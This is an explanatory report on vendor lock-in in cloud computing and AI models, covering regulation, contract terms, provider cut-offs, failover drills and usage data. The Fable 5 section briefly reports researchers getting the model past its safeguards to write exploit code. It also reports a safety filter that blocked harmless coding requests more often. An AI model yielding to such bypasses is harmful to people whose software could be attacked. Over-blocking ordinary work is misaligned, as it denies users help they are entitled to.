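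The general argument is sound, however, because TPUs were cheap enough to make the threat believable. Patel and colleagues estimate that an outside customer could rent Google's Ironwood TPU for up to 30% less than the hourly cost of Nvidia's GB200, and up to 41% less than that of the GB300. Customers care about the price of useful work, which also depends on how much of a chip's theoretical speed their engineers can achieve. Patel and colleagues assume that engineers achieve 30% when training on the GB300. A TPU rented at $1.60 an hour would then match the GB300's cost for the same work if it reached 19%.

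| Share of the TPU's theoretical speed achieved | Cost of training work compared with the GB300 |
|---|---|
| 15% | 27% more |
| 19% | The same |
| 30% | 37% less |
| 40%, the estimate for Anthropic | About 52% less |

Anthropic employs former Google engineers who know the TPU's compiler well. A company without such people might achieve only the result in the first row. It would probably also pay more than $1.60 an hour, because Patel and colleagues think Anthropic got a particularly good price. Nvidia's sales staff can make the same calculation, so they have less reason to offer that company a discount.

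A smaller customer can more simply threaten to move to another cloud. Many clouds rent out the same Nvidia chips, so switching between them requires no new kernels. A company that keeps its jobs in containers and has successfully run one job on a second cloud can ask its provider to match the second cloud's price. The possible saving is smaller than from threatening to switch chips, because any discount comes out of the cloud's margin and not Nvidia's.

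### The EU's Data Act

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch providers. A provider may require no more than two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to help the customer move data and other digital assets, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unworkable. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. The Act also bans technical, contractual and organisational obstacles to switching.

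Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge customers no more than cost for switching. From that date, they may not charge for switching at all, including egress fees. A customer that uses two clouds side by side may still have to pay for transfers between them, but only at cost.

The Act's definition of switching charges excludes early termination penalties. In the example above, the Act would save the departing company $50,000 to $90,000, but the company would still owe as much as $17.5 million on its reservation. The notice period limits how long a provider can delay an exit, but a customer can leave cheaply only if its contract is close to expiring or sets a low penalty.

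### Britain's cloud inquiry

On 31 July 2025, the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that its board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow the CMA to impose binding rules on their cloud businesses. The inquiry found that both had significant market power, each with up to 40% of British customers' spending on cloud services. It also found that egress fees, Microsoft's software licences and poor compatibility between clouds limited customers' choice. Both companies rejected the findings, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*.

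The inquiry also found that fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider in a year. Lock-in plausibly explains part of this, since customers told the CMA that moving data was expensive and that running applications on several clouds was technically difficult. But satisfied customers also stay where they are, and a count of complete switches misses companies that keep their old systems in one cloud and put new ones in another.

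The board did not open an investigation into cloud services. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) explains that it accepted voluntary steps from AWS and Microsoft in March 2026 because it expected them to bring results sooner. For British customers, both companies agreed to:

- allow 180 days of free transfers for a customer that is switching, up from 90 days at AWS and 60 at Microsoft, and write this into contracts
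- charge no more than cost for transfers between clouds that a customer uses side by side
- connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's
- set up or maintain a process through which customers and rivals can ask for better compatibility

The 180 days apply even if the customer leaves only one service. This helps a company that wants to move its training to another cloud but keep its office systems where they are. AWS also planned a free allowance for transfers over the direct connections.

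The list does little to reduce the larger costs in the petabyte example. It does not release customers from committed spend or reserved chips. The CMA said AI coding agents should reduce the engineering work of a move at least somewhat, but that the benefit to customers of the companies' changes "remains to be seen". The Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group quoted by The Stack, urged the CMA to act quickly if AWS and Microsoft fell short.

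In October 2026 the CMA reported on the first six months. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* that both companies had dropped their fees for customers who switch and had begun connecting their data centres to rivals'. The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins and access across clouds. AWS welcomed the update and cited its investment in tools that work with several clouds. EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026) reports that the CMA then sent developers a questionnaire on these subjects, with answers due by 3 December. Judging by the questions, the CMA has shifted its attention from the price of moving data to the work of rebuilding the systems around it, which accounts for more of the cost of switching.

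The CMA is dealing with Microsoft's licences separately. It has proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, including Windows, Office and databases. It must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Microsoft disagrees and says its products work well with others. If the CMA goes ahead, it intends to look early at what Microsoft charges rival clouds for its software and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot.

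### The EU names AWS and Azure as gatekeepers

The EU has gone further than Britain by placing both clouds under binding competition rules. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law for large digital platforms, making them the first cloud services to be designated. A company normally qualifies if, among other things, its service has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Cloud providers had not qualified this way because they mostly sell to companies, which makes it hard to count the people who use their services. The Commission therefore opened special investigations in November 2025.

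The European Commission designated AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act because they are the EU's two largest clouds, have led the market for nearly two decades, and have proprietary technical features that make it hard for businesses to leave (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). The Commission believes the companies' heavy investment in AI services strengthens their position.

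Gatekeepers have six months to comply with the DMA. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, identifies two rules that bear on lock-in. Article 6(6) forbids gatekeepers from restricting users who want to switch between software and services accessed through their platforms. This might help a customer replace a provider's own database or AI tools while staying on its cloud. Article 6(9) requires continuous, real-time access to data for users who want to take it elsewhere, so a company could keep an up-to-date copy with a rival and shorten the final move. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover.

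Kirkwood also notes that few of the DMA's other rules were written with clouds in mind. The Commission is conducting a third investigation into whether the law suits cloud services. Foo (2026) reports in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* that Amazon will challenge the decision in court, and that Microsoft criticised the Commission for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power. Microsoft has a point about consistency, since a customer's access rules and training jobs are as hard to move out of Google's cloud as out of Azure. But Google's cloud is smaller, with 14% of the world market against 28% for AWS and 21% for Azure, and the DMA is meant for companies whose size makes them hard for other businesses to avoid.

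| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | In force, with switching charges limited to cost | 12 January 2027, when switching charges end |
| CMA's proposal on Microsoft's business software | Consultation finished | 13 February 2027, deadline for the decision |
| Voluntary steps by AWS and Microsoft in Britain | Partly carried out | Spring 2027, next CMA update |
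| DMA rules for AWS and Azure | Designated on 8 December 2026 | June 2027, deadline to comply |
| EU inquiry into whether the DMA suits clouds | Still open | About May 2027, when the final report is due |

### What to negotiate before signing

These rules will make it cheaper to move data and may make cloud services more compatible, but customers still have to negotiate the size and length of their own commitments. The following terms matter most:

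- **The size of the commitment.** Commit to the amount the company would buy even in a bad year, and rent the rest by the hour. In the earlier example, a promise of $9 million instead of $12 million would have let the company move a quarter of its work and save $600,000 a year, as long as the smaller promise cost it less than that in lost discounts.
- **What counts towards it.** Ask for the right to spend the money on any service, chip or model the provider sells, and to carry a shortfall into the next year.
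- **Reserved chips.** Get a delivery date, with a refund or the right to cancel if the provider misses it. Ask for permission to resell unused time and to exchange the chips for a newer generation.
- **Price changes.** Ask the provider to lower the price if its own public price for the same chip falls. It may refuse for a three-year reservation, in which case a one-year term at a higher price could be the better buy.
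- **The cost of ending early.** Agree on a penalty that shrinks each month. The Data Act does not cap it.
- **Leaving.** Ask for the British terms wherever the company operates: 180 days of free transfers, including for a customer that leaves only one service. The contract should also say how long the provider will keep the data available afterwards and in what formats.
- **Credits.** Check when they expire, which services they cover and whether accepting them commits the company to future spending.
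- **End dates.** Have the spending commitment, the reserved chips and the main software licences end at about the same time. If they end in different years, the company will always have something to lose by leaving. Avoid automatic renewal, and put the notice date in the calendar.

A small customer that buys at list prices will get few of these concessions. It can still rent by the hour, which costs more per chip but means it owes nothing when it leaves. If the hourly price is 30% above a reserved price of $2.30, ten GPUs running continuously cost about $5,000 a month extra. That may be a fair price for a start-up that does not know how many chips it will need in a few months.

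## Planning for the sudden loss of a provider

A customer can plan around the end of a contract or a model's retirement date. But when a government, a vendor or a technical fault cuts off a service without warning, the customer needs a substitute already prepared. For example, Anthropic's customers lost access to its newest models on a Friday evening in June 2026.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

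Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

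The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts made the model identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic objected that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Most public information about the dispute comes from Anthropic.

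Customers lost Fable 5 even though it had a published retirement date and was sold on a second cloud. Google Cloud lists its retirement as no earlier than 8 June 2027, but such a date reflects only the vendor's own plans. Amazon also sold the model, and its customers lost it too.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible", so customers who rented it only through a cloud had to wait longer. Anthropic had also added a safety filter that blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and sent them to Opus 4.8 instead, so teams that had tested Fable 5 in June needed to test it again.

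### Where the work went

Most customers had little to move after three days with Fable 5. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had reached 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 on the company's own gateway. Security teams had more to lose, because some were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems. More than a hundred technology executives asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

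*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) uses traffic on OpenRouter to argue that Anthropic lost ground to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Week in June 2026 | Tokens sent to all models | Anthropic's share | GLM's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 0% |
| 9–15 | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 0% |
| 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 6.7% |

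The figures are weak evidence of a mass move away from Anthropic. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June at about a fifth of Opus 4.8's price, so it would have won customers anyway. The zeros also leave out an older model, GLM-5.1, which *Quantitative Analysis* puts at about 63 billion tokens a day, or nearly 2% of the first week's traffic. Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5% between the second week and the fourth, but it was still roughly a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out.

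Other data suggest a small effect. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, close to its April level, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 points in June, to 42.4%, though this would still count a firm that kept its subscription but moved most of its work elsewhere. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that the suspension hurt Anthropic's revenue growth in June, but that growth has since recovered.

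None of these sources tracks individual requests, so the number that moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 is unknown. That switch was the easiest one for customers because it needed no new contract, account or request format. Switching would have been much harder if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models.

### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the US military six months to stop using its products. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and said that a vendor must not "insert itself into the chain of command" (Fortune, 2026).

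Anthropic was then the only company with AI models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The Pentagon had not applied its two-source rule for contractors to its own language models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later called relying on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

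In March the Pentagon's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to start the transition, according to *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Capacity (2026) cites users in the department who thought replacing Claude could take up to 18 months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael's estimate on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to iNews24 (2026), a Korean news site that cites the BBC. The move took a little over seven months, well short of the 18 months some users had feared but about five weeks longer than Hegseth had allowed.

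According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, installing another model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on Claude is expected to take much longer. Administration was also slow. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes two nearly identical memos from the Pentagon's chief information officer, which moved the deadline first to 2 September and then to 29 September. The Air Force's own order, which was less than a page long, came seven weeks after the second memo.

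Contractors also had to remove Claude from their defence work, which meant first finding where they used it. A company may use an application without knowing that its supplier sends requests to Claude. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes one expert who expected "a flurry of waiver requests", partly because contractors would struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. The ban did not cover contractors' other work. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, stressed that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts.

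The courts then disagreed about whether the ban was legal. Hegseth had made designations under two laws. In August a federal judge struck down one designation and blocked a wider government ban, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A contractor in that position should disable its connection to the vendor but keep the code, prompts and tests, because it may be allowed to use them again.

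### Rivalry, rule enforcement and outages

A vendor may also cut off a customer that is about to join a competitor. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic withdrew most of the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a coding tool. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf rented some Claude capacity from other hosts and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts.

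In January 2026 Anthropic stopped third-party coding tools such as OpenCode from running on its flat-rate Claude subscriptions. It said the tools posed as Claude Code, its own coding tool, and produced unusual traffic that made faults hard to trace. Rivalry may also have played a part, since Claude Code competes with those tools. Developers could still use the same models through the API, but at a higher, per-token price.

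Enforcement can also shut out a whole company at once. Anthropic suspended the accounts of 60 staff at Belo, apparently under its usage rules, and reportedly restored them after about 15 hours. OpenAI enforced its rules on a larger scale in June 2024, when it told developers in China and other places it did not serve that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to eligible customers in China through Azure, so a second seller did help those customers.

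Outages are usually shorter but come without notice. On 20 October 2025, a fault in the automatic updating of AWS's internet address records caused about 15 hours of disruption to services that relied on its Virginia data centres. Two AI vendors that depended on those data centres could have failed at the same time.

| Cause | Cases | What helps | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government order against one model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Another model from the same vendor, a second vendor, an open-weight model | The same model through another cloud, a notice period |
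| Government order against a vendor | Claude at the Pentagon | A second vendor, an open-weight model, a list of every product that uses the vendor | Any other model or cloud from which the customer gets the vendor's products |
| Commercial rivalry | Windsurf | A second vendor, another host for the same model, a notice period | Another model bought directly from the same vendor |
| Enforcement of rules | Coding tools, Belo, OpenAI's block on China | A second vendor, and sometimes another seller of the same model | A gateway that uses the suspended account |
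| Outage | AWS in October 2025 | A second vendor or host on separate computers | A notice period, a second vendor in the same data centre |

### What a gateway does

A gateway receives a request, converts it to the chosen vendor's format, adds the vendor's access key and returns the answer. If the request fails, the gateway can send it to the next model on a list. *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) gives an example that requests Fable 5 and lists Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 as substitutes. That list would have kept an application running in June, but it would not help if Anthropic suspended the customer's account, because Anthropic owns all three models.

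The gateway does not test whether the substitute model performs adequately. A different model may omit the page number from an answer or misread the prompt, and the gateway will still treat the answer as a success. The gateway also must not redirect embedding requests, since the results would not match the stored embeddings. If a company uses one vendor for both embeddings and answers, losing that vendor can therefore stop both search and answers. A simple keyword search needs no model and can serve as an inexpensive backup.

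The gateway that switches a customer between vendors can also fail. Suppose two vendors each work 99.5% of the time and fail independently. In a 30-day month, a customer with one vendor loses 216 minutes of service. With both vendors and a perfect switch between them, it loses about one minute. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time adds 43 minutes. The customer still has much less downtime than with one vendor, but the gateway causes nearly all of it.

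A gateway's owner can also change. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe announced that it had agreed to buy the gateway OpenRouter. The companies did not disclose the price. Payments Dive cites a New York Times report that put it at $7.5 billion, based on one unnamed person. Stripe declined to comment. Bacudo (2026), in *Stripe to acquire OpenRouter in AI model gateway deal*, noted at the time that the sale still had to meet closing conditions.

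OpenRouter's chief executive presents the company as a neutral layer between developers and models. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* calls it a "strategic control point", since customers choose, use and pay for models there. Both can be true today, but customers have no guarantee that fees or the choice of models will stay the same under a new owner. Customers can limit their dependence on OpenRouter by holding their own accounts with two vendors and keeping a tested way to call those vendors' models directly.

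### Choosing a substitute

A second vendor helps with every cause in the table, as long as it has enough capacity and the customer has already approved its contract, security and handling of data. The document service described earlier handles 40,000 questions a day at 10,000 tokens each. If a fifth of them arrive in the busiest hour, the service needs about 1.3 million tokens a minute. A reserve account limited to 200,000 tokens a minute could answer only 15% of that hour's questions, and a request for a higher limit might take days when the first vendor's other customers are requesting the same.

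Two vendors may be subject to the same government. In June 2026 the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A European company that used Anthropic and kept OpenAI in reserve could have lost access to the newest models from both. Older models from both companies remained on sale, so this risk matters most to customers who need the best model available.

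European firms have few local substitutes, and France's Mistral still trails the American laboratories. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) quotes Marc Warner, head of the British AI company Faculty, as saying that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a US cut-off seriously. The same article cites a survey in which 43% of respondents put cost and performance ahead of keeping AI under local control.

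An open-weight model avoids some of this risk, because no vendor or government can remotely switch off a copy on the customer's own machines. A government can still forbid its use, as the Pentagon did with Claude. The cost of keeping a copy depends on how quickly it has to start. Keeping gpt-oss-120b ready on one rented chip costs about $2,200 a month, compared with $140,000 for Kimi K3. Storing Kimi K3's weights costs only about $30 a month at $0.02 per gigabyte, but the company would then have to find chips and set up the model in an emergency. Most companies would do better to arrange an account with a host that already runs the model, and to store a copy in case the host fails too.

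Contract notice periods help only when the vendor has a choice. No contract would have let Anthropic ignore the June order, and Forrester's *Total Recall* argues that the availability of a model is no longer just a commercial question. A contract can still limit the harm when a vendor enforces its rules. The customer can ask the vendor to suspend only the user it suspects, name a person who handles urgent appeals, allow data export during a suspension, and refund prepaid spending. Small customers on standard terms will rarely get these promises, so they have more reason to keep a second account.

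Some services don't need a full substitute. If the document service loses its language model, it can still show employees the passages it found without writing an answer. Suppose a total loss costs the company $10,000 per working day. Fable 5 was unavailable for 12 weekdays, so a similar loss with no substitute would cost $120,000. A reserve that costs $24,000 a year is worth buying only if the yearly chance of such a loss is above 20%, or if the reserve also prevents enough losses from shorter outages. If showing the passages alone cuts the daily loss to $3,000, the reserve would save only $36,000, and the yearly chance would have to exceed two in three.

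### How to run a failover drill

Failover means switching to a substitute when the normal service fails. Companies often set it up without testing it, so they find an expired key or a missing permission during a real emergency. A drill reveals such faults while the normal vendor is still available.

The team should begin in a test system, then repeat the drill on a small share of live traffic before it moves everything for a few hours. It should include the busiest hour, because a reserve that works on Sunday may be too small on Monday morning. These four exercises cover the causes above:

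1. Block one model but leave the vendor's others available. This imitates the loss of Fable 5.
2. Disable the vendor's keys and block its web addresses everywhere, including in staff coding tools and suppliers' products where possible. Changing one line in the gateway's settings is not enough, since the aim is to find requests that do not pass through the gateway. The team should also assume that it cannot log in to the vendor's website or read any files and conversations stored there.
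3. Turn off the gateway and call the second vendor directly.
4. Block the cloud region that hosts the service, and check whether the reserve depends on it too.

The team should set the pass marks before it starts. Reasonable ones for the document service might be:

| What to measure | Example of a pass |
|---|---|
| Time from the failure to the first answer from the substitute | Under one minute if the switch is automatic, 30 minutes if a person makes it |
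| Requests that fail after the switch | Fewer than 1% |
| Correct answers on the company's saved test questions | No more than three percentage points below normal |
| Waiting time in the busiest hour | 95% of answers within ten seconds |
| Cost per answer | No more than twice the normal cost |
| Earlier conversations | Staff can open all of them |

A small drill can miss a high failure rate. A service that fails 10% of the time would still pass a 20-request drill about one time in eight. If 300 requests in a row succeed, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% would fail.

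If a vendor stops responding without returning an error, each request may wait a minute before the gateway tries another model. The usual remedy is a circuit breaker, which makes the gateway stop sending requests to a vendor after several failures and try it again later with a single request. If an agent has already sent an email or changed a file when its model fails, restarting the task may repeat that action, so the application has to record each completed action and let the substitute model continue from there.

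The drill should also include switching back to the normal vendor. The team can send back a small share of the traffic first and run the saved questions again, since the model may have changed while it was unavailable, as Fable 5 had. Running the drill every three months, and after any change of model or gateway, would catch most expired keys and forgotten limits. A company that can't run full drills that often can send 1% of its ordinary requests to the second vendor all year, which keeps the account working and lets the company notice early if that vendor's answers get worse.

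## Telling lock-in from preference in usage data

A customer may stay with a vendor because they prefer its product or because switching is too hard. Staying shows only that B, the extra value of the rival's offer, is smaller than the switching cost, S. The customer is locked in only if B is also above zero, which a retention rate can't show. If 90% of a vendor's customers renew, they may all think its product is the best available or all wish they could leave. Some may never have looked at a rival.

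### Comparing old customers with new ones

New customers have built nothing on the product yet, so their S is close to zero. If they go elsewhere after the vendor raises its price or a rival releases something better, while old customers stay, then something other than the product's merits is probably keeping the old customers. If new customers keep choosing the product too, they presumably prefer it.

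The table uses invented figures for a vendor whose rival has just released a cheaper model.

| Old customers who stay | New customers who choose the vendor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | Most customers prefer the product |
| 90% | 30% | Up to 60% of old customers stay for some other reason |
| 35% | 30% | Very little holds anyone |

The 60% is probably too high, because old customers already chose this vendor once and may have needs that it suits unusually well. It would be fairer to compare old and new projects at the same company. A rival's offer to pay for the move also helps separate lock-in from preference, because it removes most of S. Customers who still stay either prefer what they have or haven't given the offer much attention.

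Public data rarely allow such comparisons. Most of the evidence on language models comes from OpenRouter, where a developer can change models by editing one name in the code. Because switching is so easy, users who stay with a model there are more likely than most to prefer it. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market and that large companies with negotiated contracts are mostly absent. Quick departures on OpenRouter are therefore weak evidence about customers such as a bank that spent six months getting one model approved.

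### The early users who stayed

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. It grouped users by the month they started with a model and measured how many were still using it in later months. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, and the share was about the same for those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. Users who started with either model in later months left sooner. GPT-4o mini had one lasting group, from its launch month of July 2024, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had none.

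The researchers, from OpenRouter and its venture capital investor a16z, call this the "glass slipper" effect. In their account, a new model sometimes solves a problem that no earlier model could. People with that problem build their systems around the model and stay, while everyone else keeps trying new models.

This account combines preference and lock-in. At first the users stay because nothing else works, so B is zero or less. Once rivals can solve the same problem more cheaply, B becomes positive, and the users may stay only because of what they have built. The retention curve would look the same in both periods.

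The measure is also loose. A user counts as retained after returning even once in a month, so someone who sends one request counts as much as someone who sends thousands. A user who moved from Claude 4 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that autumn counts as lost, although Anthropic kept the customer. The later groups may have left sooner because they encountered newer models sooner, or because people who try a model in its first month tend to be more serious users. Comparing the groups on the same date, and separately for heavy users, would help rule out these explanations.

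DeepSeek's users give better evidence of preference, because some were able to leave and then came back. Several groups of users shrank and then grew again, including the one that started with DeepSeek R1 in April 2025, which recovered around its third month. Aubakirova and colleagues infer that the returning users had tried the alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their work, though the data do not include users' reasons.

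### What happened when better models appeared

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter up to October 2026. They looked at frontier models, meaning those in the top tenth for capability when they went on sale. After its first few weeks, a typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and about 96% within a year. Newer models from other developers took roughly four fifths of the lost share.

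A model's share of revenue can collapse without any customers leaving, so a falling share doesn't rule out lock-in. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year. Among the 28 frontier models still on sale after a year, the median share of revenue fell by 91%, while the median model's revenue fell by 8%. The old customers could have stayed while nearly all the growth went to newer models.

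Zhang and colleagues therefore measured model use within 277 applications. A frontier model's share of an application's traffic halved in about 12 weeks, compared with about nine weeks for the same models across the platform. So the decline did not come from old applications losing business to new ones. This still doesn't establish that individual users switched models, because a growing application can have old users who keep their model and new users who pick the latest. Testing that would require following individual users through each release.

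The speed of decline varied widely by use. A frontier model's share of programming traffic halved in nine weeks, compared with 22 weeks for legal work and 29 for role-play. In translation it did not fall at all. Role-players might be more attached to their models, but they might also gain less from a more capable one. Zhang and colleagues tested the second idea with a formula:

yearly rate of decline = θ × (1 − s) × g

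Here θ measures how strongly users of that kind favour more capable models, s is the model's share of the traffic, and g is how fast the capability of the models in use is growing. For programming, θ is 3.03, g is 1.04 and s is only a few per cent, so the formula gives a decline of about 6% a week, compared with a measured decline of about 8%. For trivia, θ is 0.54, and the formula gives about 1% a week, compared with a measured 2% or so. Across 12 uses, the predictions were about right on average, although the formula has no term for switching costs.

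That suggests slow-moving users on OpenRouter mostly had less to gain from moving. The test is imperfect because θ comes from users' past choices, which include any reluctance to switch. Translation is a clear exception. The formula predicts a decline of about 3% a week there, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that translators were still adopting each model during most of its first year.

Switching costs do show up as delay. When a better model appears, users take about five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual adjustment. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the work of testing a new model and fitting it into existing software. A heavy user gains enough from the better model to make up for that work within weeks, but a light user may never do so.

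### Moves within one vendor's range

Fradkin found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, took users from Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had no obvious effect on rival models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had earned more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue, lost three quarters of its share within four weeks, so its users could change models quickly. They may have stayed with Anthropic because their code and prompts suited its models, or because they wanted the best programming model and thought Anthropic still made it.

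Zhang and colleagues estimated how much more readily users replace a model with another from the same developer than with a rival's. On a scale from 0 (no more readily) to 1, their estimate was 0.21, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.39. Users therefore have a modest attachment to the vendor, but we can't tell from this figure how much of it comes from technical ties and how much from liking the brand.

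### What prices reveal

Aubakirova and colleagues compared prices and usage across many models and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. They conclude that demand responds little to price, but the expensive models are often better, so the comparison hides much of the response to price.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. A 10% lower price was associated with about 5.5% more use when they ignored differences between models, and about 11% more when they compared hosts of the same model on the same day.

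Even 11% is low for copies of the same model on a platform that makes changing hosts easy and favours cheaper hosts by default. Hosts differ in speed and data handling, and some users may never compare prices. A weak response to price is therefore poor evidence of lock-in, since it occurs even where S is close to zero.

A price rise on a popular proprietary model would be a better test, but such rises are rare. In Demirer and colleagues' data, closed models, those whose weights the owner keeps private, changed price about once a year. Zhang and colleagues mention two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in August 2026, whose developers raised low launch prices after many people had adopted them. A vendor would do this if it expected customers to be locked in, but also if they had tried the model and liked it. Using all the price changes in their data, Zhang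 and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise lowers a model's share by about 3%, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

### Why users paid more for closed models

Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and earned 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025, although open-weight models were far cheaper. They report that open models cost on average 15.66% as much as closed ones over the whole period, which makes closed models about six times as expensive. Their separate average for the summer is $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a ratio of about eight.

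The open models scored 89.6% as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. That figure ranged from 83% on a programming test to 97% in a comparison based on people's votes. Some open models were both better and cheaper than closed ones. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on both science and programming at less than a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 had far more users.

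| Explanation | Would new customers also choose the closed model? | What would make customers leave |
|---|---|---|
| Better quality on hard tasks | Yes | An open model that does those tasks as well |
| Trust in the vendor | Yes | A trusted host, or a contract that accepts liability |
| Habit or inattention | Not if they compare offers | Information about the alternatives |
| Switching cost | Not if the open model suits them | Help with the move, or a rewrite they need anyway |

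Quality can justify a larger premium than the test scores suggest. Suppose a closed model completes 80% of a company's programming tasks and an open one completes 72%, which is 90% as many. The open model then makes 80 more mistakes in 1,000 tasks, which cost $800 to fix if each takes an engineer ten minutes at $60 an hour. At 20,000 tokens per task and the summer prices, the open model saves only about $33, so the closed model is worth its price if it prevents at least four mistakes in 1,000 tasks.

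An economic model described in Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts that, even without lock-in, users with low-value tasks will take a cheap open model and those with high-value tasks will stay with an expensive one. OpenRouter's traffic partly fits this prediction. Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play and casual chat made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek usage, while programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude usage.

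Quality is a weaker explanation for cases like GPT-4.1, unless the tests missed something important. Trust may matter more. Most of the strongest open models came from Chinese companies, and Nagle and Yue have met organisations that believed a Chinese model would expose their data even if it ran on their own computers. They were wrong about where the data go, but this belief would deter new customers as much as existing ones, so it isn't a switching cost.

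Some usage also suggests inattention. Nagle and Yue note that some users of outdated closed models could move to newer closed models that are both better and cheaper. When the same company sells both, the customer can move without changing vendor. The work of retesting prompts may explain some of the delay, but many customers probably haven't looked for a newer model.

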